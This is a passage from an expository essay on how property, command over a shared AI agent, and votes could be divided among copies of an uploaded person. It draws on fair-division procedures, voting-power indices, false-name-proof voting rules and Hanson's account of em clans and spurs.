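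The method works for any number of people. If *n* people bid, with a highest bid of *h* and an average bid of *m*, the bank has *h* − *m* left after everyone has taken a fair share, so each person gets an extra (*h* − *m*)/*n*. The method also works for several items at once, so the copies could bid for the job along with the house if the employer would accept either of them.

Samuelson (1980) showed that Knaster's method is the only one that meets several plausible requirements of equity. Its main drawback, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Knaster Inheritance Procedure*, is that the winner needs ready cash. In one of the chapter's examples, an heir who wins a house has to find $114,875. Ada's savings make this easy for A. If she had left only the house and $100,000, A would have had to borrow $250,000 to keep it.

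Bids also depend on the bidders' wealth. A poor sister may love a house more than her rich brother does and still bid less. Two new copies have equal wealth, so their bids are a better guide to how much each wants the house, but this changes if one of them later makes a fortune.

### Why waiting makes bidding more useful

At the moment of copying, A and B want the same things equally strongly. If both bid $600,000, the average bid equals the highest and there is no surplus to share. They have to toss a coin for the house, and the winner pays the loser $300,000. Each ends up with half the house's value, which they could have arranged without bidding. But losing this toss is much less bad than losing one for all of Ada's authority, because the loser gets compensation that both consider fair.

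As the copies diverge, both can do better than half. With two bidders, each gains a quarter of the difference between their bids.

| House is worth to A | House is worth to B | A pays B | Each gains above half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| $650,000 | $550,000 | $300,000 | $25,000 |
| $700,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| $900,000 | $500,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |

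The copies could therefore divide the savings at once and wait to decide about the house until they know what they want. But somebody has to look after the house in the meantime, and the copies may disagree about that too.

These gains depend on honest bids, and copies know enough about each other to bluff. If B guesses that A will bid $700,000, B can bid $690,000. A still wins but has to pay $347,500, so B gains $47,500 at A's expense. A can also bluff by bidding low. If A guesses that B will bid $500,000, A can bid just $510,000 and reduce the payment to $252,500.

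If both bluff, both lose. B's $690,000 beats A's $510,000, so B has to take a house that B doesn't want and pay A $300,000. Each ends up $50,000 below half by their own valuation. They could undo the loss by trading afterwards, if they were still willing to deal with each other.

In the usual mathematical model, bidders know only the range of values that the others might have. People who expect to lose then bid more than the item is worth to them, and people who expect to win bid less. The item still goes to whoever values it most, and the shares are fair on average, though not in every case. Copies may not fit that model, because a recent copy knows much more than a range about what the other would value. If both trusted the agent to estimate what the house is worth to each of them, they could protect themselves by letting it do so.

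### When a copy makes more copies

Suppose A and B have settled everything and each holds property worth $900,000. B then makes nine copies, while A makes none, so eleven people now continue Ada's mental life. The agent could divide all the property equally among the eleven, or it could divide B's half among B and the nine copies and leave A's half alone.

| Rule | A's share | B's line together | Each person in B's line |
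|---|---|---|---|
| Per head | 1/11, about $164,000 | 10/11, about $1,636,000 | 1/11, about $164,000 |
| By line | 1/2, $900,000 | 1/2, $900,000 | 1/20, $90,000 |

Sandberg's proposal seems to support division by line. He wrote that when you copy yourself, the copies should divide "your possessions", and A's half no longer belongs to B. Inheritance law has a similar rule. As FindLaw's *Per Stirpes* explains, if a woman had three children and one has died leaving children, each living child gets a third and the dead child's children divide the remaining third. The comparison is imperfect because the grandchildren inherit only when their parent is dead, while B may be alive and sharing with nine newcomers.

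Recalculating per head rewards the line that copies fastest. If B makes a single copy, B's line goes from half of the estate to two thirds, and A loses $300,000 without doing anything. B's own share also falls, from $900,000 to $600,000, but if B agrees with Parfit, she may regard the new copy's $600,000 as almost as valuable as her own. A's best defence is to make copies as well. If each line grows to ten, each has half of the estate again, and everyone has $90,000 minus the cost of copying.

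The per-head rule also makes ownership insecure. A could not safely spend $900,000 on a new business if B might be entitled to most of it next week.

Under division by line, new copies in B's line reduce the shares within that line and leave A's share unchanged, which removes the incentive to copy at A's expense. Such a share is conserved, meaning its total stays the same however many copies there are. A vote could be conserved too. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that split into several successors. If an agent may spend 100 units and two successors each keep that limit, they can spend 200 between them. Zhu and Wang's system instead divides the agent's unspent allowance among its successors, so splitting never creates new spending power.

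The drawback of dividing by line is that shares depend on the order in which people split. If the laboratory starts three machines at once from Ada's scan, each person gets a third. If it starts two, and a minute later makes the third person by copying B, then B and the new copy get a quarter each and the other person gets half. The three people may be almost exactly alike, but two of them get $150,000 less than they would have if a technician had started all three at once. A sensible law might treat all the copies made in the first day or so as one split.

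It would also need a rule for the scan file. If someone runs the file again ten years later, the new person, C, continues Ada's life as directly as A and B do but belongs to neither line. Giving C a third of Ada's estate would make A's and B's property as insecure as it is under the per-head rule. It would be better to make whoever ran the file provide for C.

### A hundred poor copies

Dividing by line protects A but not the people B creates. If B's line grew to a hundred, each would have $9,000. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* raised this problem about a hundred clones.

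Giving every copy full social support creates the opposite problem. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that anyone content to live on the minimum could make as many copies as possible and leave the government to pay or collapse. If the minimum were $20,000 a year, a hundred copies would cost $2 million a year. If the copies had to share one person's support, each would get $200 a year.

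In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect rapid copying to exhaust a universal basic income in this way. To show that limits on copying need not reflect prejudice against digital people, they imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs before creating the child, or by handing out a fixed number of permits.

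A bond would work well with division by line. At 5 percent interest, $400,000 provides $20,000 a year indefinitely, so B could afford to make one copy, leaving each of them with $450,000. A third person would reduce the shares to $300,000, which is too little. B could make more copies if emulations were cheap to run, as Shulman and Bostrom think likely. If an emulation needed only $2,000 a year, B's $900,000 could support a line of twenty-two. A line of a hundred would still be too poor, because each member's $9,000 would yield only $450 a year.

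A bond favours the rich, who could afford to make many more copies than anyone else. Permits avoid this if people can't sell them, but then a government has to decide how many copies of each person there should be.

### Dividing command

Once A and B have divided the property, the agent can take orders from A about A's things and from B about B's. This would end many of their quarrels, but some of Ada's affairs don't belong to either copy alone. People still write to her old address, and she has a final tax return to file. Both copies also have a stake in her invention. If they pooled their savings, as Sandberg allows, they share those too.

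For matters like these, the copies could divide command by area. A might control the house and the invention, and B the pooled savings and the correspondence. They could draw the boundary by cutting and choosing, with A sorting the tasks into two areas and B picking one. The agent would then need only one copy's approval for each order, and neither copy could block the other out of spite.

Zhu and Wang's system has a similar rule for software agents. When an agent splits, any permission that only one holder may have goes to at most one successor. The system does not determine which successor should get each permission, and Zhu and Wang do not discuss copied people.

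Areas of control that look separate can still conflict. Suppose A controls the house, B controls the money, and the roof needs a $40,000 repair. Either A can spend whatever the house needs, which gives A power over the money, or B can refuse to pay, which gives B power over the house. A fixed yearly budget for the house solves this unless repairs exceed the budget, as they might after a storm.

Two harmless orders can also be harmful together. Suppose A tells the agent to put the details of the invention in a shared folder, and B, who is in charge of correspondence, tells it to send the folder to a business contact. Each copy stays within its own area, but together their orders give away the secret. Zhu and Wang describe the same danger in software when one successor can read sensitive data and another can send data out. They propose checking the whole action against a single grant of authority.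 Neither A's grant nor B's covers the whole action, so Ada's agent would have to refuse unless both agreed. Where areas overlap, both copies must again approve, which favours whichever of them wants nothing to happen.

Some conflicts involve no shared order. If A evicts a tenant from the house and the tenant complains publicly about "Ada", B's reputation suffers too. The agent's time is also limited, and A may want it to supervise the builders on the same afternoon that B needs it to negotiate with a bank. Giving each copy a separate agent would solve the scheduling problem but not the reputation problem.

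No list of areas can cover everything. If an aunt leaves a painting "to my niece Ada", the painting is not part of the house or the savings, and B's authority over the correspondence doesn't give B the painting, even if the news came by letter. The copies need a default for whatever they forgot to assign. They can divide unassigned property equally or bid for it. They could take turns making urgent decisions, provided that the agent keeps a record of whose turn it is.

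## Sharing one vote or giving each copy its own

The copies can settle between themselves who gets a forgotten painting, but what happens to Ada's vote affects the whole electorate. Suppose every copy has a full vote from the day it wakes up. A's candidate for mayor is 1,900 votes behind a week before the election, and running a copy until polling day costs $300. A could spend $600,000 on 2,000 copies, who would share A's politics, and the candidate would win by 100 votes. If the copies then merged back into one person, A would not have to keep supporting them. A rule of one vote per copy therefore allows anyone with enough money to do this, which is called vote packing.

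Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, calls the problem the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagines a self-aware machine that has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court described procreation as a basic civil right. The machine claims the right to copy itself, since it has no other way to reproduce. Its copies then ask to be counted when seats in Congress are allocated, and eventually to vote. Granting these claims would overwhelm the system of government, so Calo asks whether the machine should lose the right to copy or the right to vote.

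Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They also point out that digital minds could become an enormous majority, and democratic principles would then entitle them to control welfare payments and the system of property rights. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones".

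### Dividing one vote among the copies

One change Shulman and Bostrom mention is making people share their voting power with the copies they create. Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, turns this into a rule that counts each biological person once, as they were before any copying. An upload inherits that person's vote. If the upload makes copies, or if the biological person is still alive, they all share one vote and need some way to split it or decide who casts it.

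Dearnaley applies the same count to human rights and moral worth, which is much harder to accept. A right not to be tortured can't be split between A and B the way a vote can. Counting their suffering as one person's would also conflict with the principle that a being's origin doesn't affect its moral status. The reason to ration votes is that they give people power over others. That reason doesn't apply to A's protection from torture, which takes nothing away from anyone.

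A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposes a version that covers only votes. Everyone who has one vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy divides their voting power with the copy. If copies start out with their maker's opinions, copying doesn't change the balance between the parties, which shifts only when somebody changes their mind. A and the 2,000 copies would have 1/2,001 of a vote each. They would gain nothing by merging after the election either, as long as a merged person holds the combined shares of those who merged.

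If B later made a copy, the commenter's rule would leave A with half a vote and give B and the new copy a quarter each, as with property divided by line of descent. Dearnaley's rule would also allow equal thirds, in which case A would lose a sixth of a vote because B made a copy.

The election office could count half a vote from each of Ada's copies, or give them a single ballot to fill in together. When A and B disagree, both methods have the same effect on the result, because two opposed half votes cancel out and a joint ballot they can't agree on stays blank.

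Dividing the vote works much less well for copies who have lived apart for thirty years. A might run a farm while B is a judge in another city, and they might disagree about almost everything. Both pay taxes and obey the laws, as identical twins do, but each has only half the vote a twin has. The rule also doesn't work for a new mind that a company designs, because it continues nobody's life and so has no earlier vote to share. Such minds must either never vote, however long they live, or get votes of their own, which lets the company pack elections by making more of them.

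### Making copies wait

Another commenter in *Ideas wanted* would give copies their own votes after a moderate period, so that they have time to diverge from the original. The discussion compares this with having children, who may grow up to share the values their parents teach them but cannot vote for eighteen years. An eighteen-year wait would defeat A's plan for the mayoral election. It would also give A and B each a full vote well before their thirtieth year apart.

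Someone willing to wait could still pack a later election, but it would cost more. If a copy costs $2,000 a year to run, eighteen years cost $36,000, and A's $600,000 pays for 16 extra votes instead of 2,000. But Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. A copy running at a thousandth of human speed would cost only $2 a year, or $36 for the whole wait. It would experience those eighteen years as less than a week and would hardly diverge.

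Counting eighteen years of experience instead of calendar time creates the opposite loophole, because a copy running a thousand times faster than a human would reach eighteen years in less than a week. The law would have to require eighteen years of both. Even then, copies who earned their own living would cost A nothing, and A could wait for as many of them to qualify for a vote as the economy would employ.

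Testing for divergence directly would be better if anyone knew how. One commenter thinks people would easily cheat a test requiring some percentage of difference. Another expects people to design emulations that don't diverge, since those would be the most useful for winning votes. A third points out that if a government required copies to differ from their makers in ways that changed how they voted, it might as well set the policy itself.

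Somebody also has to hold Ada's vote during the wait. The proposal assumes an original who keeps it, but A and B woke up in the same second. They could each have half a vote for eighteen years and a full vote after that. This protects next week's election and treats long-separated copies like twins. But 2,001 people sharing one vote would still end up with 2,001 votes, so society would have to limit how many copies people may make as well as change its democracy.

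### Votes in proportion to speed

Hanson concludes that one vote per emulation works badly but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. A mind running at ten times human speed would have ten votes. Because cost is proportional to speed, the same hardware could run 2,000 copies at human speed or one copy 2,000 times as fast. Either would have 2,000 votes, so making copies would bring no extra votes compared with speeding up. A question in *Ideas wanted* suggests another reason to weight votes by speed, since someone living at ten times human speed experiences a four-year term of office as forty years.

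Someone else in the discussion objects that the rule gives more power to the rich, because they can buy speed. The reply is that money can already buy political influence, probably more cheaply. This does little to answer the objection in the mayoral election, where A could rent enough hardware for polling day to be sure of winning. The law could reduce the problem by basing votes on each mind's average speed over the previous year. A's 2,000 copies, running for one week, would then be worth about 38 votes, and each vote would cost more than $15,000.

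If votes were weighted by running speed, copies who have lived apart for decades at human speed would have one vote each, as they should. But biological humans can't speed up, so a few hundred fast emulations could outvote a city.

Hanson warns that speed-weighted voting requires intrusive monitoring. Emulations can change speed by changing hardware, so officials would have to know how fast every mind had run all year, including minds on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society will have to monitor such computers anyway, because someone could secretly imprison or mistreat a mind inside one. They suggest that a digital inspector could report any crime it found and then discard its memories of everything else. Dividing a vote among copies requires only a record of who copied whom, and Hanson expects emulations to want reliable copying records for other reasons.

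| Rule | Votes A gains by running 2,000 copies for a week | A and B after thirty years apart | What officials must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 2,000 | One vote each | Who is alive on polling day |
| One vote divided among the copies | None | Half a vote each | Who copied whom |
| Full vote after eighteen years | None | One vote each | When each copy began and how fast it has run |
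| Vote weighted by average speed over a year | About 38 | One vote each, at human speed | How fast every mind has run all year |

*Ideas wanted* also includes a proposal to replace ballots with a composite mind that would represent everyone. Each person would contribute some of their memories, and engineers would merge those that were nearly identical. A's 2,000 new copies would add almost nothing to A's contribution, whereas A and B, after thirty years apart, would contribute memories of two different lives. In principle, this handles both cases correctly. But it would give enormous power to whoever did the merging, and voters could not check the result by counting.

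### Two copies and one decision

If A and B have to fill in one ballot or decide about one house, they need a way to vote between themselves. With two equal votes, a majority means both of them, so majority rule is the same as unanimity. Like the rule requiring both signatures, it favours the status quo, and therefore B in the dispute over the house. But if Ada had ordered the agent to sell within a year unless her successors agreed otherwise, the same deadlock would have given A the sale.

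The copies could give a casting vote to someone else, such as Ada's fiancé Marcus. He would then decide every dispute, because two copies who disagree are always tied. Giving the casting vote to A would in effect make A senior, since B could never win an argument.

Alternation keeps the copies equal, but how they alternate matters. If A is in charge on Mondays and B on Tuesdays, they will keep reversing each other's orders about a sale until a buyer signs on a Monday. It works better if the copies take turns settling disputes and each decision stands. Even then, A can start a trivial dispute, such as one about curtains, when B's turn comes, and B must either use up the turn on it or let A decide.

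Another option is to give each copy twelve votes a year to divide among disputes as they like. If A casts five on the house and B casts seven, B wins, but A has seven left for later disputes and B has only five. This lets the copies express how much they care about each dispute. If both care only about the house, however, they will each cast all twelve votes on it and tie again.

A coin toss gives each copy an even chance and suits a decision they will make only once. It is dangerous if a copy can bring the same proposal back. If A demanded a sale every week and a coin decided each time, the house would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining unsold after ten weeks. The copies would have to agree that a proposal that loses the toss cannot be raised again for a year or more.

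### Why equal shares can give unequal power

Suppose B now makes a copy, B2, and splits B's half of the votes equally with B2. A has 1/2, and B and B2 have 1/4 each. Any decision about their shared affairs requires more than half of the votes. The total number of votes is the same as before, but A has become more powerful.

The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by how often that voter is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every group that could pass a proposal and identifies the members whose votes each group needs to pass it.

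| Group that can pass a proposal | Share of the votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/4 | A and B |
| A and B2 | 3/4 | A and B2 |
| A, B and B2 | 1 | A |

A is decisive three times, and B and B2 are decisive once each. Dividing by the total of five gives A a power of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Before B2 existed, A and B could pass something only by voting together, so each had a power of 1/2. B and B2 together now have a power of 2/5, down from B's original 1/2, even though their combined share of the votes is the same as B's was.

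This is because B has lost a veto. A used to need B's agreement to pass anything, but now B2's is enough, so A can deal with whichever of them asks for less. B and B2 still can't pass anything without A, because their votes add up to exactly half. If they always voted together, they would act as one voter, and A's power would return to 1/2. Sharing B's original votes between them therefore preserves the balance of power here only as long as they vote together, which becomes less likely as they diverge.

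Under the other standard measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, voters join a group one at a time in random order, and a voter's power is the chance that their arrival turns the group into a winning one. A is decisive in four of the six possible orders and the others in one each. Their powers are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so B's line has lost even more by this measure.

Requiring unanimity would reverse the effect. Each of the three copies would have a power of 1/3 on either index, so B's line would have 2/3. This gain is smaller than it looks, because B could already block everything and B2 adds no blocking power. But if B and B2 each want something in return for their consent, A has to satisfy two people instead of one.

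Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, studied the general problem of voters who split their weight between two identities. In their simplest examples, three voters have two votes each, and one of them splits into two voters with one vote each. Before the split, that voter's power is 1/3 in every case. The effect of the split depends on how many of the six votes a proposal needs.

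| Votes needed | Combined Banzhaf power after the split | Combined Shapley–Shubik power after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting in two can at most double a voter's power on either the Shapley–Shubik or the Banzhaf index, but can also reduce it by a factor that grows with the number of voters. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that when several big voters each split into many identities, their combined Shapley–Shubik power can never exceed twice their share of the votes. No finite limit of this kind holds for the Banzhaf index.

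B could work out in a few minutes what effect making B2 would have. Aziz and colleagues also proved that with many voters and large weights, it can be very hard to tell whether any voter could gain by splitting. The copies would therefore be wise to agree on how a split affects the voting rule before any of them has a reason to split.

### Voting when nobody knows who is a copy

A divided vote works only if somebody knows who copied whom. Researchers have studied which voting rules are possible without that knowledge, mainly because people can vote in online polls from several accounts. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can get a better result by voting more than once. They usually also require participation, meaning that nobody can get a better result by not voting. B2 is a real person, not a false name, but a new copy who votes just as its maker does affects the count in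 the same way as a second account.

Majority rule fails the test, as the example of A's 2,000 copies shows. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves how many other voting rules the two requirements exclude. Suppose A has voted and a copy with identical preferences then votes too.

1. Because the rule is false-name-proof, the extra vote cannot produce a result that A likes better.
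2. Because of participation, the extra vote cannot produce a result that the copy likes less.
3. A and the copy rank all the results in the same order, with no ties, so the result must stay the same.

Such a rule can depend on which opinions people hold but not on how many people hold each one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show that it must ignore who the voters are and cannot treat all the options alike. Suppose there are two voters, one who wants to sell a house and one who wants to keep it. If they swap opinions, a rule that ignores who the voters are must give the same answer as before, but treating selling and keeping alike would require the opposite answer. The same symmetry left Ada's agent unable to choose between A and B.

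A voting rule that uses chance can give people no reason to cast extra votes, even votes that differ from their own. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every such rule that also treats the options alike and gives nobody a reason to abstain. With some fixed probability, each of these rules picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree.

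This rule can be as good as an ordinary vote with a coin toss for ties when A and B are the only voters. It works badly for an electorate, because a single dissenter is enough to make a coin toss decide the election. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give the example of a vote of 100 to 1, which a coin would still decide.

A rule can also remove the reason to make extra copies by favouring one option. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a result by Fioravanti and Massó about voters who choose which items to approve from a list, and whose view of each item doesn't depend on the others. If the rule must be false-name-proof, never reward lying and leave every combination of items possible, then each item needs either a single vote or everyone's vote. For the sale of a house, these are the familiar rules that either copy may act alone or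 that both must agree. Both rules let one person overrule all the rest.

Even this result depends on the items being independent. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee member who would gladly hire either of two professors but thinks having both would cause chaos. If voters can have such preferences, no rule can be false-name-proof and satisfy participation while also keeping every combination possible, treating the items alike and depending only on voters' favourite combinations.

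### Supermajorities and charges for extra votes

Officials who can't identify the extra voters may still know roughly how many there are. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes how Shahaf and colleagues used such estimates to protect the status quo from fake voters, and *Safe Voting* (2020) gives the rule for a single proposal. If everyone votes and a share *s* of the votes is fake, the proposal should need more than (1 + *s*)/2 of all votes to pass. If 200 of 1,000 votes are fake, the proposal needs more than 600. Any 601 votes in favour include at least 401 from the 800 genuine voters, so the fake voters cannot force a change that most genuine voters oppose.

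Fake voters can still obstruct a change. If all 200 vote against the proposal, it needs the support of about 75 percent of the genuine voters. Once a third of the votes are fake, they can block a change that every genuine voter wants. Applying this rule to copies would also require a law defining which copies count as extra, since none is fake in the ordinary sense.

Wagman and Conitzer instead assume that the first vote is free and each extra vote costs *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. For two options, the best false-name-proof rule picks any side that has all the votes. Otherwise, the leading side wins with probability 1/2 plus *c* times its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If *c* is 0.15, a side that leads by 3 to 2 has a 65 percent chance. One more vote would raise that by 15 points, which equals its cost, so buying it gains nothing. In a large electorate,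 very close results are rare, and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

Wagman and Conitzer found that groups can defeat this rule by sharing the cost of extra votes. Copies with the same politics would be very good at this. Suppose each side has two votes, and two allies buy one extra vote each. Their chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, so each gains 0.30 and pays only 0.15. Even the best rule that resists such groups often picks the less popular option. If *c* is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, it does so at least 40 percent of the time in a very large electorate.

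These results assume that officials can't tell which votes belong together. With a reliable register of copies, they could see that A and the 2,000 copies have one vote between them, and could count everyone else's votes by ordinary majority rule. The main remaining fraud would be registering a copy as an unrelated person. Investigators could probably expose a week-old copy by comparing its memories with its maker's. It would be harder to expose a copy that had lived apart from its maker for decades, but that copy would have a much better claim to a separate vote.

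## Joint ownership by the copies and Hanson's clans

The law decides who may vote in a public election, but Ada could have arranged her private affairs as she liked before the scan. She could have transferred her house, her savings and the right to direct the agent to a company, with instructions to issue half its shares to each person who woke up. The agent would then take orders from the company, and "the company" would still refer to exactly one thing after the split.

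Under this kind of delegated ownership, the copies own shares in a legal entity, and the entity owns the property. Sandberg sketched a version in 2001, in the laws he invented for a fictional world. In some of that world's jurisdictions, a person and a copy form a kind of corporation in which they have an equal say and own the shared resources equally. If they part ways, they can split the corporation by standard legal means. Sandberg gave no further details, but ordinary companies and trusts already have most of the rules that such an entity would need.

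A and B can still disagree within a company. If each has half the shares and only one wants to sell the house, the vote is tied. But the agent no longer has to work out which of them is Ada. It only has to check whether an order came through the procedure that Ada laid down, which both copies remember choosing.

### What the rules have to cover

Ada would first have to decide what to put into the company. If she put in everything, A could not rent a room without a company decision, so suppose she sets aside $300,000 for each copy. The company then holds the house and $600,000 in cash, worth $1.2 million in total. The company should also take on any debts. Otherwise a lender might find that the borrower no longer exists and that the company owns her house.

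Some things should stay out of the company. It can't sensibly hold A's consent to a change in A's own mind, or the promise to marry Marcus. Recordings of the copies' minds are the most dangerous thing to put in, because if the company owned a recording of B, its manager could start another B without asking and decide what that person woke up to. Each copy should hold the key to their own recordings, and nobody should run the original scan of Ada again unless A and B both agree.

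To prevent deadlock, Ada could name a manager, such as a friend or a professional trustee, while she was still one person. The manager would direct the agent, and A and B could dismiss the manager if both agreed. But a manager who always sided with A would keep the job, because A would never agree to the dismissal. A safer arrangement would end the appointment every two years unless both copies renewed it, and have an outside body choose a replacement if they couldn't agree on one.

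A copy who wants to leave needs a buyer and a price for its share. If A left, the company could pay A its $600,000 in cash, and B would own the house alone. A company that held only the house would have to sell it or pay A in instalments. The rules should also charge a departing copy for a share of any losses from earlier decisions, or each copy would rush to leave first when an investment looked bad. A would also leave knowing the company's passwords and the secret of Ada's invention. The company could change the passwords, but it would need a contract to limit what A did with the secret.

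If B makes another copy, B2, the simplest rule is that B2's shares come out of B's half. The company should also make B and B2 vote their half as a block, so that A does not gain power by dealing with them separately.

It is less clear whether B should need A's permission to make B2 at all. A loses no property, but B2 is one more person who knows the company's secrets, can damage Ada's reputation and wants the same kind of job as A. These effects are minor with three copies but could be severe with thousands.

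### Hanson's clans

Hanson predicts joint ownership on that larger scale in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of one human's copies and known to outsiders by a single name, like "John". Members would trust their clan more than people now trust their families or an identical twin. Clans would therefore act as units when they raise money, accept liability for damage, negotiate wages, buy goods and take part in politics. In 1994 Hanson had suggested that large copy families would find obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures.

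One advantage of acting as a unit is control over wages. Suppose ten copies of Hanson's contract lawyer earn $60,000 a year each, and an eleventh would push everyone's wage down to $56,000. If a lawyer needs $30,000 a year to find life worth living, the eleventh would earn $26,000 more than that. The member who made her would lose only $4,000 and might think it worthwhile. But the other nine would lose $36,000 between them, so the clan would be $14,000 a year worse off. Hanson wrote in 1994 that some families might centralise decisions about copying for this kind of reason, so that members would no longer be free to copy themselves, while in others informal mechanisms might be enough.

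A clan could have a veto over its members' copying, and each member could have a veto over being copied. Either veto could exist without the other. Hanson thinks that emulations that could veto copies of themselves would feel a stronger ownership of their existence. If only the clan had a veto, its leaders could stop B from making B2 and then make B2 themselves.

Hanson suggests that competitive clans might commit to decision markets for large decisions. If a clan is considering retraining its lawyers as engineers, for example, speculators trade two contracts that pay out according to the clan's income in five years. The clan refunds all trades in the first contract if it doesn't retrain, and all trades in the second if it does. If the first contract has the higher price, speculators expect the clan to earn more by retraining, so it retrains. This could suit a clan better than voting, because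 a thousand copies may all share the same mistaken opinion, and outsiders can profit by betting against it.

Such a market needs a measurable goal, and Hanson mentions profit and long-term influence. Traders could forecast the price of Ada's house, but they could not work out how much B's attachment to it should count.

Hanson expects clans to avoid situations where members argue or compete. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the book's explanation. Emulations who make a plan and then split up to carry it out will probably feel that they are all the same person, whereas copies who openly disagree will see themselves more as different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and dwell more on shared memories of early life than on recent opinions.

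That might hold a clan together, but it would be a bad way to settle the dispute over the house. The agent might receive only A's order because B had learned not to give one.

Hanson also expects the emulations' world to select for personalities that are good at governing people with the same personality. A clan whose members quarrelled all day would lose work to one whose members got on. This argument applies to clans that have survived fierce competition. Ada's copies are the first two of their line, so Hanson's 1994 remark fits them better: some families of copies might be very loyal, while others might fight constantly.

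Loyalty inside a clan can be a problem for outsiders. If a firm's accountant and its auditor both belong to the John clan, the audit is worth much less. Hanson thinks clan nepotism would be harder to deal with than family nepotism is now. According to a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, modern institutions give up the extra cooperation of strong family clans to gain flexibility and specialisation, and societies of emulations will be wary of copy clans for the same reason.

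### Whether rights belong to the clan or its members

Sandberg's fictional world also has a much stronger form of joint ownership. Some jurisdictions give rights only to the "dividual", which is all of a person's copies taken together, and the dividual owns the property. If one copy robs a bank, the whole dividual has to answer for it in court, and the court can delete a copy as a kind of physical fine. Illegally deleting a copy counts only as vandalism.

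Ada's agent would then have one legal principal, but the law would not specify what that principal wanted when A and B disagreed. The copies would also lose nearly all protection. Even after A and B had been apart for thirty years, a court could end B's life for a robbery that A committed in another city.

Bostrom and Shulman give a more careful argument for collective rights. The law already holds a woman of sixty responsible for what she did at twenty, although she may have little in common with her younger self. Instances of one AI could be much more alike than that, so they might share rights and responsibilities. The same reasoning could apply to A and B in their first week.

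Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The woman of sixty continues the life of the woman of twenty and was shaped by her choices. After the split, A does not continue B's life, and B's actions don't shape A. A could be almost exactly like B and still have had no chance to prevent the robbery.

Bostrom and Shulman's examples, intellectual property and reputation, are easier cases because the instances hold them in common. They add that a set of copies may live off the intellectual property they embody, which a single act of piracy could destroy. A clan that can sue the pirate as one body protects all its members at once.

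Collective liability can work for money too. If a clan has to pay whenever a member causes damage, it has a reason to supervise its members, and it knows them better than any insurer could. It could recover the money from whoever was at fault. Prison and deletion can't be transferred to the guilty copy afterwards, so only the copy who committed the crime should face them, or both copies if the crime happened before the split.

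### Copies who live for an hour

Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in this economy. A spur is a copy that someone makes at the start of a workday and that ends or retires by the end of it. Many spur tasks would take only an hour as the spur experiences it. He estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although their makers would lose the chance to learn from the work.

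When a spur of A wakes, it continues Ada's mental life as fully as A does. If that were enough for a vote in the company, A could make a few spurs before every meeting and outvote B. A spur should therefore have no shares, and only as much authority as its job requires. For example, a spur made to get the roof repaired could direct the agent to pay a builder up to $40,000, but would have no other authority.

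Spurs need control over their own ending. Hanson says that emulations would regard the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. A can easily accept this in the morning if A expects to be the one who goes home, but by evening the spur, which remembers agreeing, may have changed its mind.

Slow retirement would be a kinder alternative, and Hanson expects it to be very cheap. But someone who made four spurs on each of 250 working days would add 1,000 retirees a year. Even if each retiree cost only $2 a year, the annual bill would grow by $2,000 every year.

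A clan could also keep workers for years and deny them shares by calling them spurs. Clock time would be a poor way to tell spurs from members, since a copy running at a thousand times human speed experiences about six weeks in an hour. The rules could instead make any copy a full member after a week of experience, though this would give the clan a reason to end its spurs before the week was up.

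Spurs with no authority could still help to settle disputes. Suppose A wants to sell the house for a reason that A has promised to keep secret. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed system that holds two spurs and lets out only one bit of information. A's spur explains the reason to B's spur, who reports whether B would agree. Both spurs then end or retire. B learns the answer but not the secret, and has some reason to trust the answer because B's spur loves the house as much as B does.

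The copies might also want to know what Ada meant by an old instruction. *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, suggests using archived minds from just before an event to establish what someone knew or intended. A and B could start an archived Ada and ask her what "for me" meant. But she would be a third person who also remembered buying the house, and she might want a share of it.

### Would the copies keep the bargain?

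Suppose copies A and B agree to divide $1.2 million equally, but each could secretly hire a lawyer for $50,000 to attack the agreement. If only one copy hires a lawyer, the lawyer wins it $100,000 from the other. If both do, the split stays equal.

| | B hires nobody | B hires a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **A hires nobody** | $600,000 each | A gets $500,000, B gets $650,000 |
| **A hires a lawyer** | A gets $650,000, B gets $500,000 | $550,000 each |

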